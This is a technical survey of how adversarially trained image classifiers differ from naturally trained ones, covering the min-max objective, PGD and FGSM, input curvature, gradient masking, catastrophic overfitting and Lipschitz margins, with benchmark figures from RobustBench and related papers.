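# How adversarially trained networks differ from naturally trained ones: loss landscape, decision boundary, class-wise robustness, smoothness and stability

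## Adversarial training, natural training and the differences between them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) states that such a change exists for virtually any image that a neural network classifies correctly.

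Adversarial training is the most common defence against adversarial attacks. Natural training fits a network's weights to the original training images, while adversarial training fits them to altered copies. At every step, the training program makes new copies, changing the images within a fixed limit to raise the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are) as much as possible.

Adversarial and natural training can start from the same architecture and the same images and still produce networks that behave quite differently. The adversarially trained network withstands attacks that reduce the naturally trained one's accuracy to zero, but it makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and its robustness generalizes poorly from training images to new ones. Researchers have tried to explain these differences by measuring how the loss curves around an image, how fast the network's output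 changes with its input, where the boundaries between classes lie, and how much a single training example affects the result.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a cat with a dog, so every experiment fixes a perturbation budget ε and a norm in which to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate (one colour channel of one pixel), and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the field's standard leaderboards, with budgets small enough that the true label should not change. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten and a hundred classes, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, a change of up to eight of the 256 brightness levels in each channel. For ImageNet, which is much larger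 and has a thousand classes, it is 4/255. CIFAR-10 also has an $\ell_2$ leaderboard, with ε = 0.5.

These budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing every one by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

### The min-max objective

Natural training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over the N training images. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside that average:

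$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(\theta,x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the network and $\delta_i$ the perturbation. The inner problem has no closed solution for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^{t},y))\big)$$

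Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step size α is 2. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the gradient at that coordinate is positive, the value rises to 102 whatever the gradient's size, because the step uses only its sign. The program then recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection Π returns it to 108. If the sign flips, the value moves back down. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead takes a single step of the full budget.

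In each training update, the program draws a batch of images and runs several PGD steps on each image with the weights held fixed. It then computes the loss on the altered images, takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights while treating the images as constants, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations, compared with one in natural training.

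### The linear case

For a linear classifier the inner maximisation has an exact answer, and it is worth working through. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the weights be w, and use the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\,x^\top w})$. Following Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, call the $\ell_\infty$ budget c. The attacker wants to raise $-y\,\delta^\top w$ and may move each coordinate by at most c. The best choice is to move coordinate j by exactly c against the label, $\delta_j=-c\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, which gains $c|w_j|$. Summed over the coordinates, the gain is c times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, and the worst-case loss is

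$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,x^\top w\,+\,c\|w\|_1}\big)$$

The maximized loss is the ordinary loss with one extra term in the exponent. A single FGSM step finds this maximum exactly because the sign of the gradient is the same throughout the perturbation budget. Deep networks need several steps because their gradients change as the image changes.

The formula also shows why tiny changes do so much damage. Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 0.01. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 shifts the exponent by about 0.96. Random noise that moves every coordinate up or down by the same 8/255 typically shifts it by about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of about 55, the square root of the number of coordinates.

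In adversarial training, raising a positive weight $w_j$ lowers the exponent for an example only if $y\,x_j$ is greater than c, the most the attacker can take away from a coordinate. If $y\,x_j$ is less than c, raising the weight raises the exponent, even when the coordinate favours the right label. Feng and Paudice use a data set of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with c = 1/4. Without an attacker, the direction with the largest margin (the distance from the nearest point to the decision boundary) weights the two coordinates 2 to 1. With the attacker, the best direction is (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate even though it favours the right label in both points. Changing from the first direction to the second lowers the margin without attack from 0.56 to 0.50 and raises the margin under attack from 0.22 to 0.25.

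Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent on the worst-case loss converges to this robust direction at any constant step size, provided that a linear classifier can still separate the data under attack. Natural and adversarial training therefore reach different solutions even when both classify every training point correctly, and the robust solution leaves out some useful evidence.

### The differences that need explaining

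Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so in practice researchers report an upper bound, the share of images still classified correctly after the attacks they have tried. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, three that follow gradients and one that only queries the network. They exclude defences that merely make gradients useless to an attacker, and they record any stronger attack that outsiders find.

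Adversarially trained networks have much higher robust accuracy than naturally trained ones. In April 2026 RobustBench listed a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network (a WideResNet-28-10, 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width) at 94.78% natural accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained entry, a much larger WideResNet trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, had 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The 2018 reference entry, which established PGD training, had 44.04% robust accuracy.

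| Data set and budget | Best robust accuracy | Natural accuracy of that network | Mean accuracy cost, similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) | 95.51% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) | 78.80% | 8.52 points |

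The last column and the two rows marked "AutoAttack only" come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the natural accuracy of 186 RobustBench entries with published results for naturally trained networks. The other two rows are from the April leaderboards.

Some of these records are uncertain. The two AutoAttack-only rows belong to MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel ranks it first, but it fell to 73.10% once the attack took the operator into account. The April leaderboard also omits a CIFAR-10 result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, in which Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% robust and 95.76% natural accuracy from their own AutoAttack run. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at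 Scale* (2024) claims an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 11.4% over the previous record after training on web-scale data, which probably puts it above the figure in the table.

Adversarial training does lower clean accuracy, but the size of the drop depends on the baseline. More than half of Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparisons use a related architecture as the baseline because nobody had published a natural result for the exact one. With exact matches only, the mean drop on CIFAR-10 is 7.92 points, close to the mean over all comparisons, while on CIFAR-100 it falls to 13.96. Bunzel's baseline for the WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, whereas RobustBench's own naturally trained copy reaches 94.78%, so the choice of training recipe for the baseline alone changes the measured drop by more than a point.

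Adversarial training also has a robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust performance on training images and on test images. The benefit of extra data is an indirect measure of its size. One method on the leaderboard reaches 57.09% robust accuracy with only CIFAR-10's own training images, and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images added and a slightly smaller network. Its natural accuracy also rises, from 85.31% to 92.16%. A naturally trained network reaches about 95% without the extra images.

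The gap also grows during training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108. After that, robust error kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images, which is called robust overfitting. This overfitting is worse at larger perturbation budgets and mild at 2/255.

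In an adversarially trained network, robust accuracy varies between classes far more than natural accuracy does, so the average can hide a class with very low robust accuracy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image also tends to trace the outline of the object, whereas in a naturally trained network it looks like noise.

### Two spaces in which a loss can be flat

Papers on this subject often call a network's loss "flat" or "smooth", but these words can refer to two unrelated measurements. Input curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, with the images held fixed.

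In the linear model, let p be the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label of an image x, and let w be the weights. The input curvature of the logistic loss is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$, and the sharpness for one example is $p(1-p)\|x\|_2^2$. Shrinking the weights at a given p therefore reduces the input curvature but does not change the sharpness.

The inner maximisation in adversarial training searches the space of images, so the objective directly penalises a loss that climbs steeply around a training image. It does not directly penalise a loss that climbs when the weights change. Any difference in weight-space sharpness between adversarially and naturally trained networks is therefore a side effect that needs its own explanation. Feng and Paudice measure this sharpness on fixed adversarial examples, because recomputing them for each change of weights would take too much computation.

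### What an explanation has to do

Each account of these differences claims that adversarial training changes some quantity and that the change matters. The first claim is hard to check because the two kinds of network differ in confidence, which affects the measurements. For example, the factor p(1−p) in the curvature of the cross-entropy loss is about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999 but 0.21 at p = 0.7, and Croce and colleagues found that robust networks are markedly underconfident. A naturally trained network can therefore look flatter than a robust one at the image itself, even if its loss rises sharply a short distance away. A fair comparison needs to specify where the quantity is measured and at what confidence.

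A quantity that differs between adversarially and naturally trained networks may still not predict how robust an adversarially trained network is. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes adversarially trained networks with robust accuracies of 29.35% and 73.71%, and a quantity that only separates adversarially trained networks from naturally trained ones cannot explain that spread. Part of the spread comes from extra data and larger architectures, so a correlation between the quantity and robustness across the leaderboard is weak evidence unless those are held fixed.

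The most demanding test of whether a property causes robustness is to impose it without training on adversarial examples and see whether the network becomes robust. Two old leaderboard entries that did this had very different results. A ResNet-18 trained with a penalty on input curvature has 38.50% robust accuracy, compared with 52.48% for the best ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples without extra data. A WideResNet trained to make its input gradients resemble images has 0.26% robust accuracy and 93.79% natural accuracy. The architectures and training recipes differ, so the exact numbers are not directly comparable, but low curvature evidently accounts for a good part of the robustness, while image-like gradients alone account for almost none.

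The $\ell_1$ term in the linear case explains why a robust network ignores weak but useful evidence and so loses some natural accuracy. It does not by itself explain why, after epoch 108, a network gets worse at resisting attacks on new images while still getting better at resisting them on its training images.

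## How the loss changes with the input: curvature and local linearity

A deep network's gradient changes with the image, unlike a linear classifier's, and input curvature measures how fast it changes. If the loss curves upward, it can rise much more within the perturbation budget than one would predict from the gradient at the original image.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same ResNet settings, one naturally and one adversarially. Both reached about 90% natural accuracy, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255 their robust accuracies were 0.0% and 44.71%. Plots of the loss against the weights looked much the same for both. Plots against the input showed a small, steep-sided valley around the image for the naturally trained network and a wide flat area for the robust one. Each plot covers only two directions out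 of thousands, so it can only suggest how the loss surfaces differ.

### A lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation

Take an image x with loss ℓ(x), and let c be the extra loss at which the network's label changes. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, H for the Hessian, and ν for the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the input curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, assume that the loss near x is close to quadratic:

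$$\ell(x+r)\approx\ell(x)+g^\top r+\tfrac12\,r^\top H r$$

Suppose a perturbation r of Euclidean length α changes the label. The linear term adds at most ‖g‖α and the quadratic term at most να²/2, and together they must reach c:

$$\|g\|\,\alpha+\tfrac{\nu}{2}\,\alpha^2\ \ge\ c$$

The left side grows with α, so α cannot be smaller than the value that makes the two sides equal:

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

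With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the smallest successful perturbation has length at least 1 when the curvature ν is zero, at least 0.36 when it is 10, and at least 0.13 when it is 100. At high curvature the bound is close to √(2c/ν), so the curvature must increase about fourfold to halve it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simplified bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, but at a curvature of 10 it gives −19, which is uninformative.

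Moving along u, the direction of greatest curvature, gives an upper bound. It has the same form as the lower bound, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖, so the two are equal when the gradient g is parallel to u. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that |g·u|/‖g‖ averaged 0.43 in a naturally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Even a ratio of 0.43 gives an upper bound of 0.137 in the example with curvature 100, close to the lower bound of 0.132.

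The slope also matters, since the bound at zero curvature is c/‖g‖. A perfectly linear loss with a steep slope is therefore still easy to attack.

### How far adversarial training lowers the curvature

A network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) is piecewise linear, so the exact Hessian of its scores is zero almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore estimated curvature from the change in the gradient over a short distance. They fine-tuned a naturally trained ResNet-18 on adversarial examples for 20 epochs and found that the curvature eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, became much smaller. Fine-tuning isolates the effect of the adversarial examples, but adversarial training normally uses them from the start.

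Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the difference on ImageNet using a Swin Transformer, an attention-based image classifier. The largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian averaged about 10⁶ after natural training and 0.75 after adversarial training. The average length of the gradient fell from 28.7 to 0.31. The standard deviation of the eigenvalue after natural training is ten times its average, so a minority of images probably dominates that average.

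Confidence cannot account for the drop in curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also divided the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient, and this normalised curvature fell from about 10⁴ to 2.17. In the linear logistic model, the gradient has length (1−p)‖w‖ and the curvature is p(1−p)‖w‖², so their ratio, p‖w‖, no longer contains the factor 1−p that makes a confident network look flat.

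Lower curvature also reduces how much an attacker gains from taking more steps. At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the naturally trained network of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM, 0.5% under seven steps of PGD and 0.2% under twenty. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0%, 57.2% and 56.9%. The fine-tuned network's gradient barely changes direction within the budget, so the direction computed at the original image is still nearly the best one at the edge. The naturally trained network's gradient changes direction more, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it.

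### Imposing the property without adversarial training

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned naturally trained networks with a penalty on curvature, a method they named CURE. Penalising every eigenvalue costs too much, so they penalised the change in the gradient along one direction in which the loss tends to curve most:

$$\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

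The vector z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h sets the distance. The classification loss used only the original images. A ResNet-18 that started with no robust accuracy at 8/255 reached 36.3% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A WideResNet reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. The adversarial training figures came from an earlier paper with its own training recipe. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran longer attacks on the WideResNet, its accuracy fell only to 41.1%.

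Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced curvature at a point with a quantity that covers the whole budget. Their local linearity measure is the largest error of the linear approximation:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

A perturbation δ within the budget can therefore change the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. This bound does not rely on a quadratic approximation. Qin and colleagues added both terms of the bound to the natural loss.

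For the cross-entropy loss, a small γ nearly guarantees a small slope, which addresses the concern that the loss could be linear but steep. For example, in a linear logistic model that gives the correct class probability p, the squared slope along a perturbation δ is (1−p)²(w·δ)² and the curvature is p(1−p)(w·δ)². The squared slope is therefore the curvature times (1−p)/p, which is 0.43 times the curvature at p = 0.7. For any correctly classified image, p is above 0.5, so the squared slope is smaller than the curvature and the loss cannot be steep without also being curved.

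The local linearity penalty did better than adversarial training at the standard budgets. On ImageNet at 4/255, it gave 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It used two gradient steps per search instead of thirty, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. Qin and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on only 1,000 images. At 16/255, the penalty lost its advantage, with robust accuracy of 6.1% compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and natural accuracy 13 points lower.

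This is not a clean test of the causal claim, though, because computing γ, like adversarial training, requires searching within the budget for a bad point, and the penalty then trains the network at that point. The two methods differ in what the search maximises.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because their method trains on unperturbed images only. If the loss is linear within the budget, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation raises it by exactly ε times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. They added that quantity to the natural loss:

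$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$$

The constant σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the network's input pixels. If the loss were linear and the two terms had equal weights, this objective would be the same as adversarial training. On ImageNet at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, a Swin Transformer trained this way had 51.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training with three PGD steps (56.16% in some of the paper's tables). Each batch took about 63% as long as in adversarial training. Raising the penalty weight to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered natural accuracy by about 1.5 points.

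| Penalty | Network, data and budget | Attack | Natural accuracy: penalty / adversarial training | Robust accuracy: penalty / adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 83.1% / 87.3% | 41.4% / 45.8% |
| Curvature, retrained by Qin and colleagues | WideResNet-28-8, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | every wrong class in turn | 84.31% / 85.11% | 45.43% / 48.79% |
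| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-8, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | every wrong class in turn | 86.83% / 85.11% | 51.13% / 48.79% |
| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | ResNet-152, ImageNet, 4/255 | untargeted, 1,000 images | 72.7% / 69.2% | 47.0% / 39.7% |
| Gradient norm (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Swin-B, ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 77.78% / 77.20% | 51.58% / 56.12% |
| Gradient norm (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 77.74% / 69.81% | 39.60% / 42.05% |

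The attacks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In every row, the penalty gives at least 90% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training does. This is strong evidence that a flat, nearly linear loss around the image causes robustness.

Curvature at the original images cannot explain the remaining 4.5-point difference in robustness between the two robust Swin networks on ImageNet, but linearity over the whole budget might. At the original images, the average gradient length is 0.31 in both networks, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue averages 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. A short distance away, along the direction of an attack, the gradient and the normalised curvature rise faster in the network trained with the penalty. Its average linearity error over the budget is also more than twice as large (1.86 × 10⁻⁵ against 8.2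 × 10⁻⁶).

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried penalizing only the gradient's direction. They trained a Swin network so that the gradient of a class score lined up with the edges in the image, and it reached 35.02% robust accuracy. The old leaderboard entry with image-like gradients reached only 0.26%, so the effect of such gradients seems to depend heavily on how training produces them. The edge objective does not prevent the gradient from also becoming shorter, and a shorter gradient would account for some of the robustness.

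### Smooth activation functions

Earlier attempts to penalise the gradient's norm had done poorly on large data sets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the failure to the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same recipe, using either ReLU or one of two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network reached 6.82% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 16.94% natural accuracy. The GELU network reached 30.00% robust and 60.34% natural accuracy, and the SiLU network 30.58% and 61.84%. The activation function mattered much less with adversarial training, where robust accuracy was 31.60% for ReLU, 32.64% for GELU and 33.40% for SiLU.

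The difference arises because reducing the norm of a gradient requires the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weights. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. The computed update therefore does not account for how changing the weights would move the jumps, which contain all the curvature of a ReLU network's scores. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it needs only first derivatives.

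How sharply a smooth unit bends matters as well. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$, the Hessian of the score is

$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma''(w_j^\top x)\,w_j w_j^\top$$

so the peak of the activation's second derivative σ″ limits the curvature for given weights. The peak is 1/4 for softplus, ln(1+eˣ), 1/2 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU. SiLU did slightly better than GELU under both training methods, as these peaks would suggest, but the gaps are under a point and could be noise. A low peak is also no guarantee, because doubling the weights into a unit quadruples its contribution.

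Qin and colleagues used softplus throughout because their measure assumes a smooth loss. In their WideResNet-40-8, changing from ReLU to softplus raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 46.89% to 49.79%. The same change slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 50.84% to 50.53%, for TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between predictions on original and altered images. A smooth activation seems to add at most a few points of robust accuracy when training already searches for adversarial examples.

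### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when gradient-based attacks fail even though successful perturbations exist. Overconfidence can cause a simple form of it. Suppose a linear classifier has weights of length 1 and an image lies 2 units from the decision boundary. The probability of the correct label is 0.88, and the quadratic bound above gives a distance of about 2.3, close to the true value. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the boundary in place, because every score keeps its sign, but raises the probability to within 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. The gradient and the curvature at the image shrink almost to zero, and the bound gives a distance of about 2,600. The quadratic approximation fails because the loss stays flat for most of the way to the boundary and then bends upward.

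PGD's sign steps ignore the gradient's size, so this kind of masking stops the attack only when the gradient rounds to zero. A jagged loss is harder for PGD to handle. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps in the inner search. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, and robust accuracy was 45.91% at four steps and 46.14% at sixteen. A network trained with two steps of the linearity search and no slope penalty reached 44.50%. Two steps were therefore enough when the search maximized the loss's departure from linearity, but not when it maximized only the loss itself.

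The usual checks for masking are that an attack with more steps should gain little, an attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that does, and perturbations made on another network should work less well than perturbations made on the network itself. CURE passed the second check: its accuracy was higher under a gradient-free attack (44.5%) than under PGD. The gradient-penalty network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues passed the third, with 63.59% accuracy against perturbations made on an adversarially trained network and 54% against perturbations made on the network itself.

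Ordinary adversarial training may cause some masking too. When Qin and colleagues replaced an attack on the strongest wrong class with one that tried every wrong class in turn, the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-40-8 fell from 55.26% to 49.79%, while that of the network trained for local linearity fell from 54.95% to 52.81%. The weaker attack would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

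### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training is fast because it computes only two gradients per update, but it is unreliable. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named its failure catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain FGSM training gave 85.18% natural accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD. Starting each attack from a random point within the budget raised robust accuracy to 44.01%, and lengthening the step slightly to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. A step of 16/255 reduced it to zero again. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% robust accuracy but took more than five times as long.

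The failure happens within about one epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time. They tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

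$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

It equals 1 when the loss is linear within the perturbation budget, and it fell sharply at the collapse. Until then, the average PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so FGSM was a good approximation until the loss stopped being linear.

The training objective permits this because FGSM evaluates the loss at only one point, a fixed distance from the image, and the loss there can fall while the loss in between rises. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network trained at 8/255 with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255, which they call epsilon overfitting. The decision boundary has wrapped around the training perturbations, leaving a misclassified pocket close to the image that PGD finds and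 FGSM steps over.

Accuracy under FGSM can even exceed natural accuracy, because the attacker uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output, and attributes it to the narrow range of directions that a single step can produce.

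Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by giving the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel value changed by the full ±ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety within the budget did not matter. They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With a random start and a 10/255 step, the average perturbation is about as long as that of plain FGSM with a 7/255 step. Plain FGSM with the smaller step reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start. Both runs used early stopping.

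The shorter perturbations that result from a random start only postpone the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start raised the largest usable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Transformers with smooth activations can collapse too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network on ImageNet with randomly started FGSM, and at epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. Training with their gradient penalty did not collapse in 100 epochs.

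If the loss of linearity causes the collapse, enforcing linearity should prevent it, and in the published experiments it does. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty on gradient misalignment, FGSM training stayed stable at larger perturbation budgets. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalised the linearity error and also avoided collapse. The better of their two versions had 45.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 43.4% for seven-step PGD training. However, that baseline looks weak, because its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 43.9%, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step training had reached 50.48% with the same architecture and budget. Li and Yu's claim that one step can match many is therefore doubtful, but the claim about stability does not depend on this comparison.

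Recent work has looked at the collapse batch by batch. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to build the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed image. Training computes both anyway, so the comparison costs almost nothing. For a small step α in direction v,

$$1-\cos\ \approx\ \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where the subscript means the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient. In one run it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their training method shortens its steps as the gradient becomes less predictable, and they report that it prevented collapse on all the data sets and architectures they tried with a single set of hyperparameters.

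*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why FGSM training does not recover from catastrophic overfitting. Pan saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training, together with a running average of its weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. The gradient of the training loss is therefore too weak in this direction to push the weights back. After the collapse, FGSM no longer raises the loss, so the network is in effect training on natural images.

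In Pan's experiment, 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The earliest to fail tended to be those whose correct class had the smallest score lead over the other classes. Images failed in a partly similar order in an independently trained copy of the network (rank correlation 0.48).

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. He applied it to a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores on natural and adversarial images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights, so it depends on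 the extra penalties to keep the average robust.

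## Lipschitz constants and the accuracy cost of robustness

Low curvature keeps the gradient steady within the perturbation budget, but a steady gradient can still be large enough for an attack to succeed. The Lipschitz constant measures how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Researchers use it to derive guaranteed margins and to study whether a network must lose natural accuracy to become robust.

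The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The local Lipschitz constant at x comes from the same inequality, restricted to inputs x′ within a radius r of x. For a differentiable function, it is at most the largest gradient norm anywhere in that region. When the budget is in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the matching gradient norm is $\ell_1$, so a linear score with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 has a constant of 30.72.

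Papers on robustness often call a network "smooth" when it has a small local Lipschitz constant, but in optimisation theory a smooth function is one whose gradient changes slowly. Neither property implies the other. The function 30t has a Lipschitz constant of 30 and no curvature, while sin(100t)/100 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a second derivative as large as 100.

Computing the global Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes. The product of the layers' constants is usually used instead, but it is an upper bound and can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies the two coordinates of its input by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product bound is 100, but the two layers together return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The global constant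 also depends on steep regions where no image lies. Adversarial training shapes the network only near its training images, so the local constant is a better measure of its effect.

### From a score lead to a guaranteed margin

Suppose the correct class leads every other class by a score of M, and each score has a local Lipschitz constant of at most L within radius r. Moving the image by a distance s lowers the correct score by at most Ls and raises any rival's score by at most Ls. The lead is then still at least M − 2Ls, so

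$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ \min\!\Big(r,\ \frac{M}{2L}\Big)$$

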